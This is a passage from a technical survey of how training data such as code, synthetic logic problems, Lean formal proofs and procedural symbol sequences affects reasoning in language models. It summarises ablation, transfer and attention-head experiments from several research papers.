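In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), who were developing small reasoning models at Meta, pretrained a model on a collection of datasets, then pretrained new models from scratch, leaving out a different dataset each time. The datasets included StarCoder (code), OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and Wikipedia. The researchers drew tokens from each dataset with equal probability so that the largest wouldn't dominate, and they repeated no example.

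They measured loss, not test scores, on three sets of sample texts for code, mathematics and general knowledge. If θ stands for the weights after training on everything and θ₋ⱼ for the weights after training without dataset j, the value of that dataset is

ΔL = average over sample texts z of [L(z, θ₋ⱼ) − L(z, θ)]

A positive value means the model predicts the sample texts worse without the dataset. If the model's average loss is 2.00 with all the data and 2.05 without StarCoder, StarCoder's value is 0.05.

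Removing FineWeb-Edu hurt performance most in all three areas, including code and mathematics. The researchers suggest that its wide range of subjects connects the more specialised datasets. StarCoder helped most with code but also lowered the loss on mathematics, and it helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath helped code. Wikipedia helped little with either code or mathematics.

The advantage of code may come partly from the choice of sample texts. The mathematics samples include texts from Algebraic Stack, a collection of source code for mathematics, and training on StarCoder would help a model predict such files even if it taught the model no mathematics. The researchers also attribute a sharp improvement in the model's predictions on a programming test, during one stage of mid-training, to knowledge acquired from mathematics. But the mid-training data included additional programming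 text, so the improvement might not be due to mathematics.

This experiment and the one by Zhao, Fang and colleagues both compare models trained with and without code, but they measure different things, which may explain why their results for mathematics seem to conflict. Predicting mathematical text well requires familiarity with its notation and phrasing, which code could improve, while solving an olympiad problem takes a long chain of correct steps. Ruis and colleagues found code among the documents that most raised or lowered the probability of mathematical answers, but they did not show that a model needs code to solve the problems.

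### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

When researchers hold the number of training tokens constant, each token of code replaces another token. The measured effect of code is therefore what the model learns from the code minus what it would have learned from the text it replaced. Suppose a corpus contains 20% code and 10% mathematics. Removing the code and scaling up the rest proportionally raises the share of mathematics to 10/0.8 = 12.5%. The model without code then trains on a quarter more mathematics and could do better on hard problems for that reason alone. Zhao, Fang and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, where they attribute the drop in mathematics performance to fewer tokens being left for mathematical data.

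Petty and colleagues tried both replacing text and adding to it. They trained models with 374 million weights, each from five random starting points. When code replaced text, every model trained on 132 billion tokens in total. When they added code, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of text, and for a share m of code the total was

N = 132 billion / (1 − m)

When code makes up half the data, the model trains on 264 billion tokens, 132 billion each of text and code. Because adding code also increases the amount of training, the researchers trained other models on text alone, matching the larger totals. The half-code model can then be compared with one trained on the same 132 billion tokens of text without code, and with one trained on 264 billion tokens of text.

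Code helped on one test of combining familiar parts in new ways, in which models learn to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a logical notation. In the fine-tuning examples, phrases like "on the bed" describe only the object of the sentence, but in the test sentences they describe the subject. Accuracy rose with the share of code, whether code replaced text or was added to it. When code was added, a fitted line puts the gain at about 8 percentage points at 50% code. These models also did better than models given extra text instead, so more training in general can't explain the gain. They also balanced brackets slightly more often as the share of code rose, but this improvement was less than a third as large as the gain in accuracy, so tidier notation probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

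When code replaced text, accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic was highest with code at 40% to 50% of the training data and tended to decline beyond that. When code was added without removing text, accuracy rose modestly up to 50%, the highest share tested. This is what one would expect if code helps with arithmetic but a model also needs enough ordinary language.

Adding code without reducing the amount of text still made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones and at some questions about general knowledge and imaginary situations. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of natural language weakens what a model learns about language, even if the amount is the same. A small network may also have too little capacity for both code and natural language. When code replaced text in training, a higher share of code significantly increased the variation between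 tasks in a large collection and improved the best results, but the average effect was not statistically significant.

Nobody has made the corresponding comparison for hard mathematics at the scale of Zhao, Fang and colleagues' models. It would require two runs, one in which code replaces only web pages while the amounts of mathematics and mixed text stay fixed, and one in which code is added to the whole corpus. If code still lowered MATH scores in both runs, it would be interfering with mathematical reasoning. If the scores no longer fell, the original drop would be due to the models having processed less mathematics. In that case, replacing mathematics with code could delay a circuit component that forms on mathematical text without preventing it from forming.

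## Training on artificial logic problems and formal proofs

Code and mathematical texts mix inference with facts, notation and layout, so it is hard to tell which of these a model learns from. Programs can generate logic problems that can be solved only by inference. The FLD (Formal Logic Deduction) corpora, which a group at Hitachi released in 2023 and 2024, are among the best-known collections of such problems.

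### How a program writes a logic problem

*Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) introduces FLD, a corpus based on a theorem of formal logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that a small set of basic rules is enough to derive all of the infinitely many valid rules of inference in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". For example, "F implies G" and "G implies H" together give "F implies H". This rule can be derived by assuming F, inferring G and then H, and concluding that F implies H. RuleTaker, an earlier corpus, used only two rules, both for applying if-then statements. FLD uses 13 basic rules, in the hope that a model that masters them can derive the rest.

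The program generates each problem in four steps:

1. It picks a rule at random and attaches others, matching the conclusion of one to a premise of the next, until the proof tree has the required depth and number of branches.
2. It fills the placeholders in the tree with formulas such as "not A, and B".
3. It adds up to about 20 distractors, which are facts that resemble the premises. For the premise "A and B imply C", a distractor could be "A and C imply B".
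4. It turns each formula into English with a random template and random words, so that knowledge of the world is no help.

The model receives the facts and a hypothesis, and must write a proof and a verdict. In a third of the problems, the hypothesis is the conclusion of the tree, and the verdict is "proved". In another third, it is the negation of that conclusion, and the verdict is "disproved". For the rest, the program deletes some premises, so the right verdict is "unknown".

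One published problem has 13 facts, most of them about a monomer. The hypothesis, slightly reworded, is that the monomer is calyculate and is a power. The proof is:

1. Fact 13 states that the monomer is calyculate and inflectional, so it is calyculate.
2. Fact 1 states that the monomer is a power and an abruption, so it is a power.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give the hypothesis, so the verdict is "proved".

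A model can't recall this conclusion from other texts, which should make such problems good material for learning an inference. A weakness of the sample is that facts 7 and 8, which the published proof doesn't use, also state that the monomer is a power, so either could replace fact 1.

### Gains on other tests

In the 2023 experiments, Morishita and colleagues trained T5, a much older and smaller language model, on 30,000 problems from one corpus and then on 300 from another. They counted an answer as correct only if both the verdict and the proof were right. Average accuracy across six artificial corpora was 62.6% without the first round of training, 78.5% when that round used RuleTaker and 81.3% when it used FLD. FLD's advantage over RuleTaker disappeared on EntailmentBank, where people wrote the proofs. On the easiest of EntailmentBank's three tasks, accuracy was 36.8% without logic training,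 39.4% after training on RuleTaker and 39.2% after training on FLD.

Training on proofs up to eight levels deep hardly improved T5's accuracy on long proofs. It solved only 7.5% of the four-level problems and almost none of the deeper ones. When the proofs used only the two if-then rules, it solved 38% of the eight-level problems. Morishita and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible proofs, which grows roughly as the number of rules raised to the power of the depth. For eight levels, two rules give 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, while ten rules give 10⁸ = 100 million.

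In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) used larger models and a revised corpus, FLD×2. The corpus has about 50 rules, a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, and distractors that leave out part of what an inference needs. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 problems, or about 100 million tokens, and tested them on 31 benchmarks other than the training corpora.

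| Tests | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Programming | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Other, mostly science and common sense | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |

The gains depended on preserving the models' existing knowledge with an optimiser that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. With ordinary training, the models ended up worse than before, presumably because thousands of random facts displaced real ones.

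Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected way. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of difficult reasoning tasks, the 70B model's score rose from 50.1 to 60.8 after logic training when the prompt had no solved examples, but only from 82.1 to 83.6 when the prompt included three solved examples and asked for a chain of thought. Even without logic training, the model could evidently do most of these tasks once it had seen how to answer, so the training gave it some of the same help as the examples.

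### Which features of the problems mattered

Morishita and colleagues also trained the 8B model on versions of FLD×2 that each lacked one feature.

| Version of FLD×2 | Logic | Other tests | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.2 | 61.5 | 52.0 |
| Vocabulary of 100 words | 52.2 | 59.4 | 51.4 |
| No distractors | 49.9 | 59.3 | 50.6 |
| Two rules | 50.4 | 59.4 | 50.7 |
| One-step proofs only | 51.5 | 59.5 | 51.1 |
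| One wording per formula | 52.2 | 59.5 | 51.3 |

They conclude that every feature is indispensable, but the logic scores support this only for distractors and varied rules. A small vocabulary and uniform wording did not lower the logic scores, and the 2023 study also found no benefit from varied wording. The lower averages come largely from the tests of science and common sense, where all five reduced versions scored about two points below the complete one and below the untrained model. A missing feature is unlikely to be the cause, because RuleTaker has only two rules and a small vocabulary, yet the model trained on it scored 61.3 on these tests.

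The listed features can't account for all the differences between corpora either. RuleTaker and a later corpus, PARARULE-Plus, match on every listed feature, but RuleTaker raised the 8B model's overall average by 2.2 points and PARARULE-Plus by only 0.2. The original FLD corpus raised it by 4.0 points, almost as much as the 4.1 from FLD×2.

Models trained on one-step proofs did nearly as well on logic as models trained on proofs of up to eight steps. If the training had taught the models to combine many statements, longer proofs should have made a bigger difference.

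### Proofs that are shorter than their label

The problems with long proofs may also have had shorter ones, because a generator builds each problem from one proof, but the finished problem can have others. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) count only mandatory steps, which every proof of the hypothesis must include. For example, the hypothesis f can be proved from the premises a, a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e and e→f in five steps by applying the implications one after another. But if the rules also allow merging two implications into one, such as b→c and c→d into b→d, there are 42 ways to combine the six premises. No step occurs in all 42, so none is mandatory.

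Problems in FLD×2 with a stated depth of five have an average of 2.1 mandatory steps. In ProofWriter, a corpus that uses if-then rules, the average at the same depth is 4.7. These counts depend on which rules a reasoner may use. Adding rules can make a mandatory step avoidable, but it cannot make an avoidable step mandatory.

To test whether this matters for training, Juran and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion weights on 3,000 problems at a time, teaching it only the verdict. Two training sets had an average stated depth of 5.8, but one had 2.5 mandatory steps per problem and the other 5.8. At first, the second set seemed better by 11 percentage points on one test. Most of that advantage came from a shortcut, because a negated hypothesis in that set was a better clue that the verdict was "contradiction". After balancing negation in both sets, the researchers found no reliable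 difference across 14 training runs in how well the models told entailment from contradiction. Training on deep problems alone did harm, since the model then answered "neutral" to half of the FLD×2 problems that had a definite answer.

Variety in the training problems helped more than depth. A mixture of problem types beat FLD×2-style data on most tests in models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The mixture kept this advantage when the researchers replaced its deduction problems with ones whose steps they had not checked. Some problems in the mixture list every fact about a small artificial world and ask whether a statement is true there. Models trained on these also treated ordinary text as complete, and answered "contradiction" when the text left a question open. Hiding some of the facts during training corrected this.

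However, the models trained on every mixture kept answering "entailment" after the researchers deleted a premise that the conclusion needed. A model that derived its verdict from the premises would change its answer, so these models probably still rely on shortcuts, even when their scores improve. Training on verdicts alone may be part of the reason, as in Maltoni and Ferrara's small networks. Problem design did matter when Juran and colleagues trained models to write out proofs. On deep problems, models trained on proofs with only mandatory steps cited sufficient premises several times more often than those trained on ordinary generated proofs.

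### Logic from programs and from other models

Algorithm problems are another source of artificial logic data. For *LogicPro*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) took 2,360 of them from the programming site LeetCode and turned each into many word problems, such as counting the ways to climb 17 stairs in steps of one or two. They ran a program for each problem and recorded its intermediate values, which Llama 3.1 70B then used to write a solution in words. This produced 540,000 worked problems.

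Four models averaged higher on a range of reasoning tests when trained on this data than when trained on any of seven other logic corpora. The original FLD ranked seventh of the eight corpora for the two smaller models and fifth for the two larger ones. Jiang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, which may have put FLD at a disadvantage, given what Morishita and colleagues found about forgetting.

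The programs' intermediate values account for only a small part of the advantage. Qwen2-7B averaged 42.2 after training on the original algorithm problems and their code, 49.0 after training on word problems that Llama had solved without the values, and 51.2 when Llama had solved them with the values. Most of the gain therefore came from the new word problems with solutions by Llama, a larger model. Qwen may have learned to reason from these solutions, or to write in Llama's style.

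Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tried to separate deduction from other kinds of reasoning. They collected solutions to three kinds of symbolic task: finding truth values that satisfy a formula (deduction), continuing a number sequence (induction), and working back from a goal to facts that would make it true (abduction). They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on one kind at a time and tested them on problems in ordinary language, including detective puzzles and claims from Wikipedia, where scores rose by up to 14.6 points.

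Training on deduction gave both models a slightly higher best average than training on induction or abduction. For Qwen3-8B, the best averages were 70.1 after deduction, 69.5 after induction and 69.3 after abduction. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were 58.7, 57.6 and 56.8. Because induction (continuing a number sequence) helped almost as much as deduction (satisfying a formula), most of the improvement can't depend on practice in deduction.

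The benefit may not depend on valid reasoning either. The solutions came from two larger models, and Cao and colleagues did not check them for validity. Training on solutions from Llama 3.3 70B gave the best average scores on ordinary-language problems, even though that model got only 33% of the deduction test problems right, compared with 82% for the other teacher. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on reasoning traces can help even if all of them end in a wrong answer. In mathematics and programming, such traces from stronger models can be better training data than solutions written by people. The paper attributes this to model-written text being closer to what the student would write itself, and rewording the human solutions with a language model also helped. A trace with a wrong answer can still contain many valid steps, so the result doesn't show that validity is irrelevant.

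Several other studies report gains outside the training format, though training on one kind of reasoning problem does not automatically help with another. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that training on problems that combine logic with numbers raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 10.2 points on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in natural English. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), adding artificial logic problems to mathematical training data raised scores on AIME and MATH-500 by 3.0 to 3.7 points on average. But adding puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual patterns, was associated with losses of 3.9 to 5.0 points on AIME.

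### What a formal proof records

A formal proof is an argument in a language that a computer can check. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes the programs that do this, called proof assistants, of which Lean, Isabelle and Coq are common examples. Large libraries of checked mathematics exist for them, and in theory these are ideal texts for learning deduction, because every accepted step is valid. This is a complete proof in Lean:

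`example (P Q R : Prop) (h₁ : P → Q) (h₂ : Q → R) (p : P) : R := h₂ (h₁ p)`

The part before `:=` gives three premises, with the labels h₁, h₂ and p, and the conclusion R. The proof itself is `h₂ (h₁ p)`, which means: apply h₁ to p, then apply h₂ to the result. It records exactly which premises support the conclusion and in what order. But it never states the intermediate conclusion, that Q is true, as a textbook would. Other proofs contain even less of the reasoning:

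`example (n : Nat) (h : 3 < n) : 2 < n := by omega`

In Lean, `omega` is a command that runs a built-in procedure for arithmetic. That procedure finds the inference, and the proof's text contains only the command. Longer proofs are often lists of such commands. Each one changes the proof state, meaning the available facts and the remaining goals. Lean displays this state to the user, but the source file doesn't contain it.

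A network could predict the next command from the proof file alone by working out the current proof state, which would be practice in deduction. It could also do this by learning which commands tend to follow one another. Many researchers include the state in the training data, which makes the task easier but leaves less for the network to infer.

Formal proofs also demand much finer steps than mathematicians normally write, according to *LeanSide* (2026). *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) replaced words like "obviously" and "similarly" with explicit reasoning when preparing textbook proofs for Lean. Sometimes the best formal proof takes a different approach. Where a textbook argues from the properties of a number in a limited range, checking every case is often easier in Lean, but this teaches little about the general argument.

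A finished proof also omits the search that led to it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover*, tried to restore some of that search. They showed the language model Claude failed proofs, Lean's error messages and the corrected proofs, and asked it to write the thoughts of someone finding the mistake. After training on such text and further reinforcement learning, their best model proved 59.8% of the competition problems in the benchmark MiniF2F within 32 attempts per problem.

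### Does training on formal proofs carry over?

Most studies of formal training data measure success within the proof language. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on Lean from research projects raised the share of complete proofs from 11% to 20%. In *Alchemy* (2024), further pretraining on altered versions of Lean theorems raised the share of proved theorems by about 0 to 4 percentage points. Greater fluency in Lean, better reasoning, or both could explain these gains.

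There is little controlled evidence that such training improves reasoning outside the proof language. *LIME* (2021) tested transfer between two formal systems. Pretraining on MetaMath proofs helped a model fill in steps of Isabelle proofs, but pretraining on Isabelle did not help with MetaMath. Pretraining on artificial symbol-manipulation tasks helped with Isabelle much more than pretraining on MetaMath did, and used a fortieth of the computation. If proofs in one formal language are of limited use for another, we should not assume that they help with arguments in English.

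The clearest evidence of transfer is in judging reasoning steps rather than producing them. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The researchers had language models solve logic and theorem-proving tasks, used a logic solver and Isabelle to mark each step as right or wrong, and trained the reward models on these marks. The trained models were better on average at judging informal reasoning. According to *VeriBound* (2026), the improvement extended to mathematics competitions and general knowledge, and the reason is unclear. Models may use some of the same components to recognise a faulty step as to produce a valid one, but the scores don't show this. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), general skill at judging answers was more useful for comparing formal proofs than specialised training in formal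 proof.

Transfer in the opposite direction is also weak. *MA-LoT* (2025) reports that training a prover only on reasoning in ordinary language barely improved its proofs in Lean. Finding an argument and expressing it formally seem to be partly separate skills. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could solve all MiniF2F problems in ordinary language, while a specialised prover of the time proved only half of them in Lean. The comparison favours ordinary language, where a correct answer doesn't require a complete proof.

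AI systems have since become far better at formal proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the publication Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof shows that a model guided by a mathematician can carry out a very long deduction in which every step passes Lean's checks. It doesn't show whether the model learned to do this from Lean files, textbooks, code or rewarded attempts. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model without one of these sources.

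A smaller experiment could test formal proofs as training data. One model would train on Lean proofs and another on textbook proofs of the same theorems, with equal numbers of tokens. A third would train on the Lean theorems with the proofs removed, to control for the effect of the statements alone. All three would then be tested on new deduction problems in English.

### Circuits before and after logic training

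The higher scores after training on FLD and similar data don't show what changed inside the models. The closest evidence on model internals comes from Kim and colleagues, who found almost the same activation patterns in GPT-2 Medium and in a copy trained further on argumentative texts. Those texts were probably the Artificial Argument Corpus, a set of one-step deductions that other researchers had used to train GPT-2. If so, training on artificial logic left the circuit for simple syllogisms largely unchanged. However, the comparison covers only one task in an old model, and one-step examples may be too simple to require a new circuit.

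Llama 3.1 8B would be a better model to study. Morishita and colleagues trained its base version on FLD×2, and Nguyen and colleagues have located the heads that choose facts and rules in its chat version. Researchers could look for these heads in the base model before and after logic training, then disable them in both to see whether the trained model loses its advantage. If the same heads already chose facts and rules before training, FLD×2 would have strengthened an existing circuit. The training run is also short, at 390 updates on 100,000 known problems, so researchers could save the weights every few updates and estimate which problems changed each head.

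## Training first on rule-generated sequences without meaning

Procedural data are sequences of symbols generated by a simple algorithm. The symbols refer to nothing, whereas artificial logic problems and formal proofs consist of statements that can be true or false. Researchers train a new model briefly on such sequences and then on ordinary text. If the model then performs better than one trained only on text, the benefit can't come from facts, vocabulary or examples of argument, because the sequences contain none.

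Common kinds of procedural data are balanced brackets, lists followed by the same list in sorted order, and simulations of a stack, a memory that always gives up its newest item first. Here is a short stack sequence:

1 2 3 P | 2 1

Each number goes on top of the stack, and P removes whatever is on top. After the bar, the model has to write what is left, from top to bottom. Here P removes 3, leaving 2 on top of 1. Real training sequences have many more additions and removals, and the model has to match every P with the symbol it removes. The numbers are arbitrary, so memorising which number usually follows another doesn't help. In Musat and colleagues' theory, such memorised pairs slow the growth of circuits that look things up in the context, which is one reason to expect procedural data to be efficient.

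*LIME* (2021), an early version of the idea, uses three symbol-manipulation tasks inspired by deduction, induction and abduction. Pretraining on them improved results on four mathematical benchmarks. According to the paper, a model won't necessarily learn those three abilities from the tasks.

### Which sequences improve which skill

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of sequence. They began with tiny transformers, most with two layers of four attention heads, and trained each on one kind of sequence and then on one test task. In the recall task, the prompt lists 30 markers, each followed by a value, then repeats one marker, and the model has to give that marker's value. The other tasks were sorting and three kinds of arithmetic.

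| Test task | Accuracy without a first stage | Best first stage | Accuracy after it | Accuracy after the same sequences in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3% | Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3% | 10.3% |
| Addition | 59.1% | Nested brackets, 16 kinds | 87.8% | 52.0% |
| Addition, digits reversed | 76.4% | Cellular automaton | 91.1% | 65.0% |
| Multiplication | 42.7% | Merging two lists without duplicates | 63.5% | 48.4% |
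| Sorting | 82.7% | Nested brackets, 8 kinds | 98.7% | 69.9% |

The last column shows a control in which the symbols in each sequence are shuffled, which destroys the order the rule produced. Most or all of the gain then disappears, so extra training on arbitrary symbols is not enough to explain it.

The gain in recall is far too large to be chance, but chance might explain the gain in reversed addition. Accuracy on that task varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 23 points without a first stage and 16 with it), and the table shows the best of about a dozen kinds of data. A first stage can also lower accuracy. After training on stacks or on copying, the models got only about 20% of the sorting task right.

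Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had reported many of these small experiments a year earlier in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. They left open why training on nested brackets helps recall but training on brackets that may cross, as in "([{])}", does not. With four kinds of bracket, recall was 98.3% after training on nested sequences and 7.3% after training on crossing ones. A plausible reason is that each closing bracket in a nested sequence must match one particular earlier bracket, which the model has to find. When brackets may cross, the model only needs to count how many of each kind are still open.

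### Less text for the same result

Jiang and colleagues then trained models with 124 million weights on larger collections of text, code and mathematics exercises. Two to four million procedural tokens at the start were enough to clearly improve results on all three. Two million tokens is 0.1–0.3% of the ordinary data. The researchers also measured how much ordinary data a model needs after procedural training to match a model trained on all the ordinary data.

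| Ordinary data | Weights in the model | Procedural tokens | Share of ordinary data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, 655 million tokens | 124 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code, 1 billion tokens | 124 million | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics, 1.6 billion tokens | 124 million | 10.4 million | 86% |
| Web text, 6.6 billion tokens | 1.3 billion | 82 million | 66% |
| Code, 10.5 billion tokens | 1.3 billion | 82 million | 75% |

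These savings correspond to modest improvements in prediction. Perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) fell from 28.8 to 27.3 for the larger model on web text. Loss falls slowly once training is under way, so matching even a small improvement can take a lot more text.

The runs on web text were also short, at about five tokens per weight. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model of 254 million weights on 100 billion tokens, or about 400 per weight. Training it first on sorting and two similar list tasks lowered its final perplexity by only 0.85%. On 17 basic skills, such as manipulating strings and forming words, this model averaged 76.8%, against 77.3% for one trained on text alone. The average was 80.3% when the first stage used brackets and 87.4% when it used purely symbolic logical derivations.

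This comparison doesn't show how long the benefit of list tasks lasts. Cheng and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and their first stage had 2.5 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as Jiang and colleagues' shortest first stage. That may be too many. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, found that bracket training improved later predictions of text only up to a point, after which more of it made them worse. With a suitable amount, their model of 1 billion weights reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens. Cheng and colleagues also kept only skills on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage had reached 80%. This favours those models over the one trained on text alone, so the result for derivations needs caution too. None of the 17 skills tested deduction.

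### Testing whether the arrangement of the weights matters

Transformers are sensitive to the size of their starting weights, so a first stage of training could help simply by changing that size, as any training does. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took the best small models and shuffled the weights within each layer before training them on the test task. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement.

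| Test task | Random start | Trained weights, shuffled | Trained weights, intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11.3% | 17.2% | 98.9% |
| Addition | 59.1% | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| Addition, digits reversed | 76.4% | 82.9% | 90.1% |
| Sorting | 82.7% | 94.2% | 98.7% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that rescaled weights can't explain the benefits. Their conclusion is convincing for recall and ordinary addition, but for sorting, shuffled weights kept about 70% of the gain, so most of that gain may well come from the scale of the weights.

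Another simple explanation is sharper attention. Heads that concentrate on a few tokens might be useful for many tasks, whichever tokens they pick. Jiang and colleagues measured this with entropy. If a head gives a share p_i of its attention to token i, its entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Attention spread evenly over n tokens has an entropy of log n. After stack training and then the recall task, five of a model's eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8, the same as even attention over about two tokens. The other three had entropies near 3.0, the same as even attention over about 20 tokens.

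The researchers took the weights from the end of the stack stage and transferred only the three sharpest heads. These heads worked at least as well as the full set, while the three most diffuse heads gave almost no benefit. But when the researchers forced three heads in an ordinary model to the same low entropy, recall stayed far below that of the stack-trained model. The benefit evidently comes from where the heads attend, and sharpness is a by-product.

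### Transferring attention or MLP layers alone

Jiang and colleagues also kept only the attention layers or only the MLP layers from the first stage, gave the rest new random weights and trained the whole model on the task. These are the results for recall:

| First stage | All weights kept | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a list | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
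| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

After training on the first three kinds of data, the attention layers carry the useful part, and the other trained weights seem to interfere. With brackets, which produced the main result, the entire benefit is lost when only the attention layers or only the MLP layers are transferred. Perhaps the two kinds of layer depend on each other. But the 2025 experiments kept the vectors that mark each token's position only in full transfers, and only if the first stage's sequences were long enough, so the missing part might be those vectors.

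Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues combined attention layers from a model trained on removing duplicates with MLP layers from a model trained on a cellular automaton. Models that started from these combined layers reached 94.4% on recall, 99.4% on sorting, 80.3% on ordinary addition and 82.9% on reversed addition. Models that used only one of the two kinds of data did badly on at least one task.

In the larger models, the best layers to keep depended on what the model trained on next. Keeping only the attention layers worked best for uncommented Java code, and keeping only the MLP layers worked best for English. A model that kept only its MLP layers needed 42% of the web text to match ordinary training, compared with 55% for one that kept everything. The benefit from MLP layers is puzzling if they mainly store facts, since procedural data contain none.

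### Why these experiments still identify no circuit

The transfer experiments provide more evidence than a test score alone because they alter the weights while keeping the data for the test task the same. They show that the first training stage left something useful in a particular set of weights, and that the arrangement of those weights matters. This partly supports the second causal link, from data to components.

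These experiments don't show what the transferred weights compute. "The attention layers" covers every head in the model, and even the three sharp heads have no known function beyond attending to few tokens. The researchers also intervened on the starting weights and then trained the whole model, so by the end the transferred heads might have been computing something different, or other heads might have taken over their function. Identifying a circuit would require patching the trained model to find which head locates the marker and which one copies the value. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as future work, and it should be manageable because the model has only eight heads.

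Hu and colleagues came somewhat closer by testing components after the model had trained on text. They trained a model on crossing brackets and searched for the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting them. After training the model further on web text, they replaced the outputs of the other half with averages. The model then predicted text and judged grammar better than when they kept a random half of the heads or only the heads that mattered least for brackets. So heads that formed on brackets still contributed to handling English. However, half of all heads is a large group, what each head does is unknown, and the tests concern grammar rather than deduction.

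### Cellular automata and induction heads

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) first trains models on changing patterns on a grid. A cellular automaton updates every cell by the same rule, based on the states of the surrounding cells. Here the grid has 12 × 12 cells, each in one of ten states, and the rule is a tiny neural network with random weights. Each sequence uses a new rule and shows the grid at successive steps, with every 2 × 2 block as one token. A model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

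Lee and colleagues trained models of 400 million to 3 billion weights first on 164 million tokens generated by automata, then on text, code or mathematics. The larger models usually ended with perplexity 4–6% lower than with ordinary training. A 3-billion-weight model kept its advantage through 98 billion tokens of web text, or about 33 tokens per weight. Training first on the automata's tokens even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

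The researchers then looked for heads that behave like induction heads, using random sequences that occur twice. They counted a head if it scored higher than 99% of the heads in untrained models. After automaton training, roughly a fifth of all heads passed, 22 times as many as in untrained models. In a separate test, they randomized the weights in parts of the model before the text stage. Replacing the attention weights harmed later predictions most.

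Induction heads are a plausible link between automata and text, but the evidence is incomplete. Models trained on text alone also form these heads, and Lee and colleagues didn't disable them to see whether the advantage disappeared. Other experiments suggest that copying alone is not enough. When Hu and colleagues used exact repetition such as "123123" as a first stage of training, it never improved later predictions of text. Sabry and Belz used repeated snippets, which made induction activity appear earlier but didn't improve scores.

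Results on which layers to keep also conflict. After training on automata, keeping the MLP weights made predictions of web text worse, but Jiang and colleagues got their best results on web text by keeping only the MLP weights from training on list tasks. Which layers help probably depends on the procedural data, the text and the model, so there is no general rule that reasoning transfers through attention.

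### Effects that perplexity misses

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested whether a first stage has effects that don't show in how well a model predicts text on average. They trained models of 135 and 360 million weights on stack sequences and then on educational web pages. The stack stage added about 1% to the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs in the prompt, without writing any steps. The smaller model's scores measure how much its answers overlap with the correct ones, out of 100.

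| Question set | Text only | Stack, then text |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| HotpotQA | 41.3 | 43.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.4 | 51.2 |

The two versions of this model predicted web text about equally well. At 360 million weights, the stack model predicted text slightly worse but still did better on the first two question sets. That result is less certain because there was one pretraining run per condition.

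The gains appeared in every type of question where one answer feeds into the next, but not consistently in questions that compare or merge independent facts. The small network of Wang and colleagues also used different circuits for these two kinds of question, although it stored the facts in its weights.

Shinnick and colleagues isolated this skill with an artificial task. A prompt lists, in random order, the links of a circle of ten symbols, such as a→b, b→c and c→d, and asks which symbol comes a given number of steps after another. The symbol three steps after a is d. Models with a stack stage learned to follow chains of up to four steps almost perfectly, while models trained only on text still failed at four steps at the end of fine-tuning.

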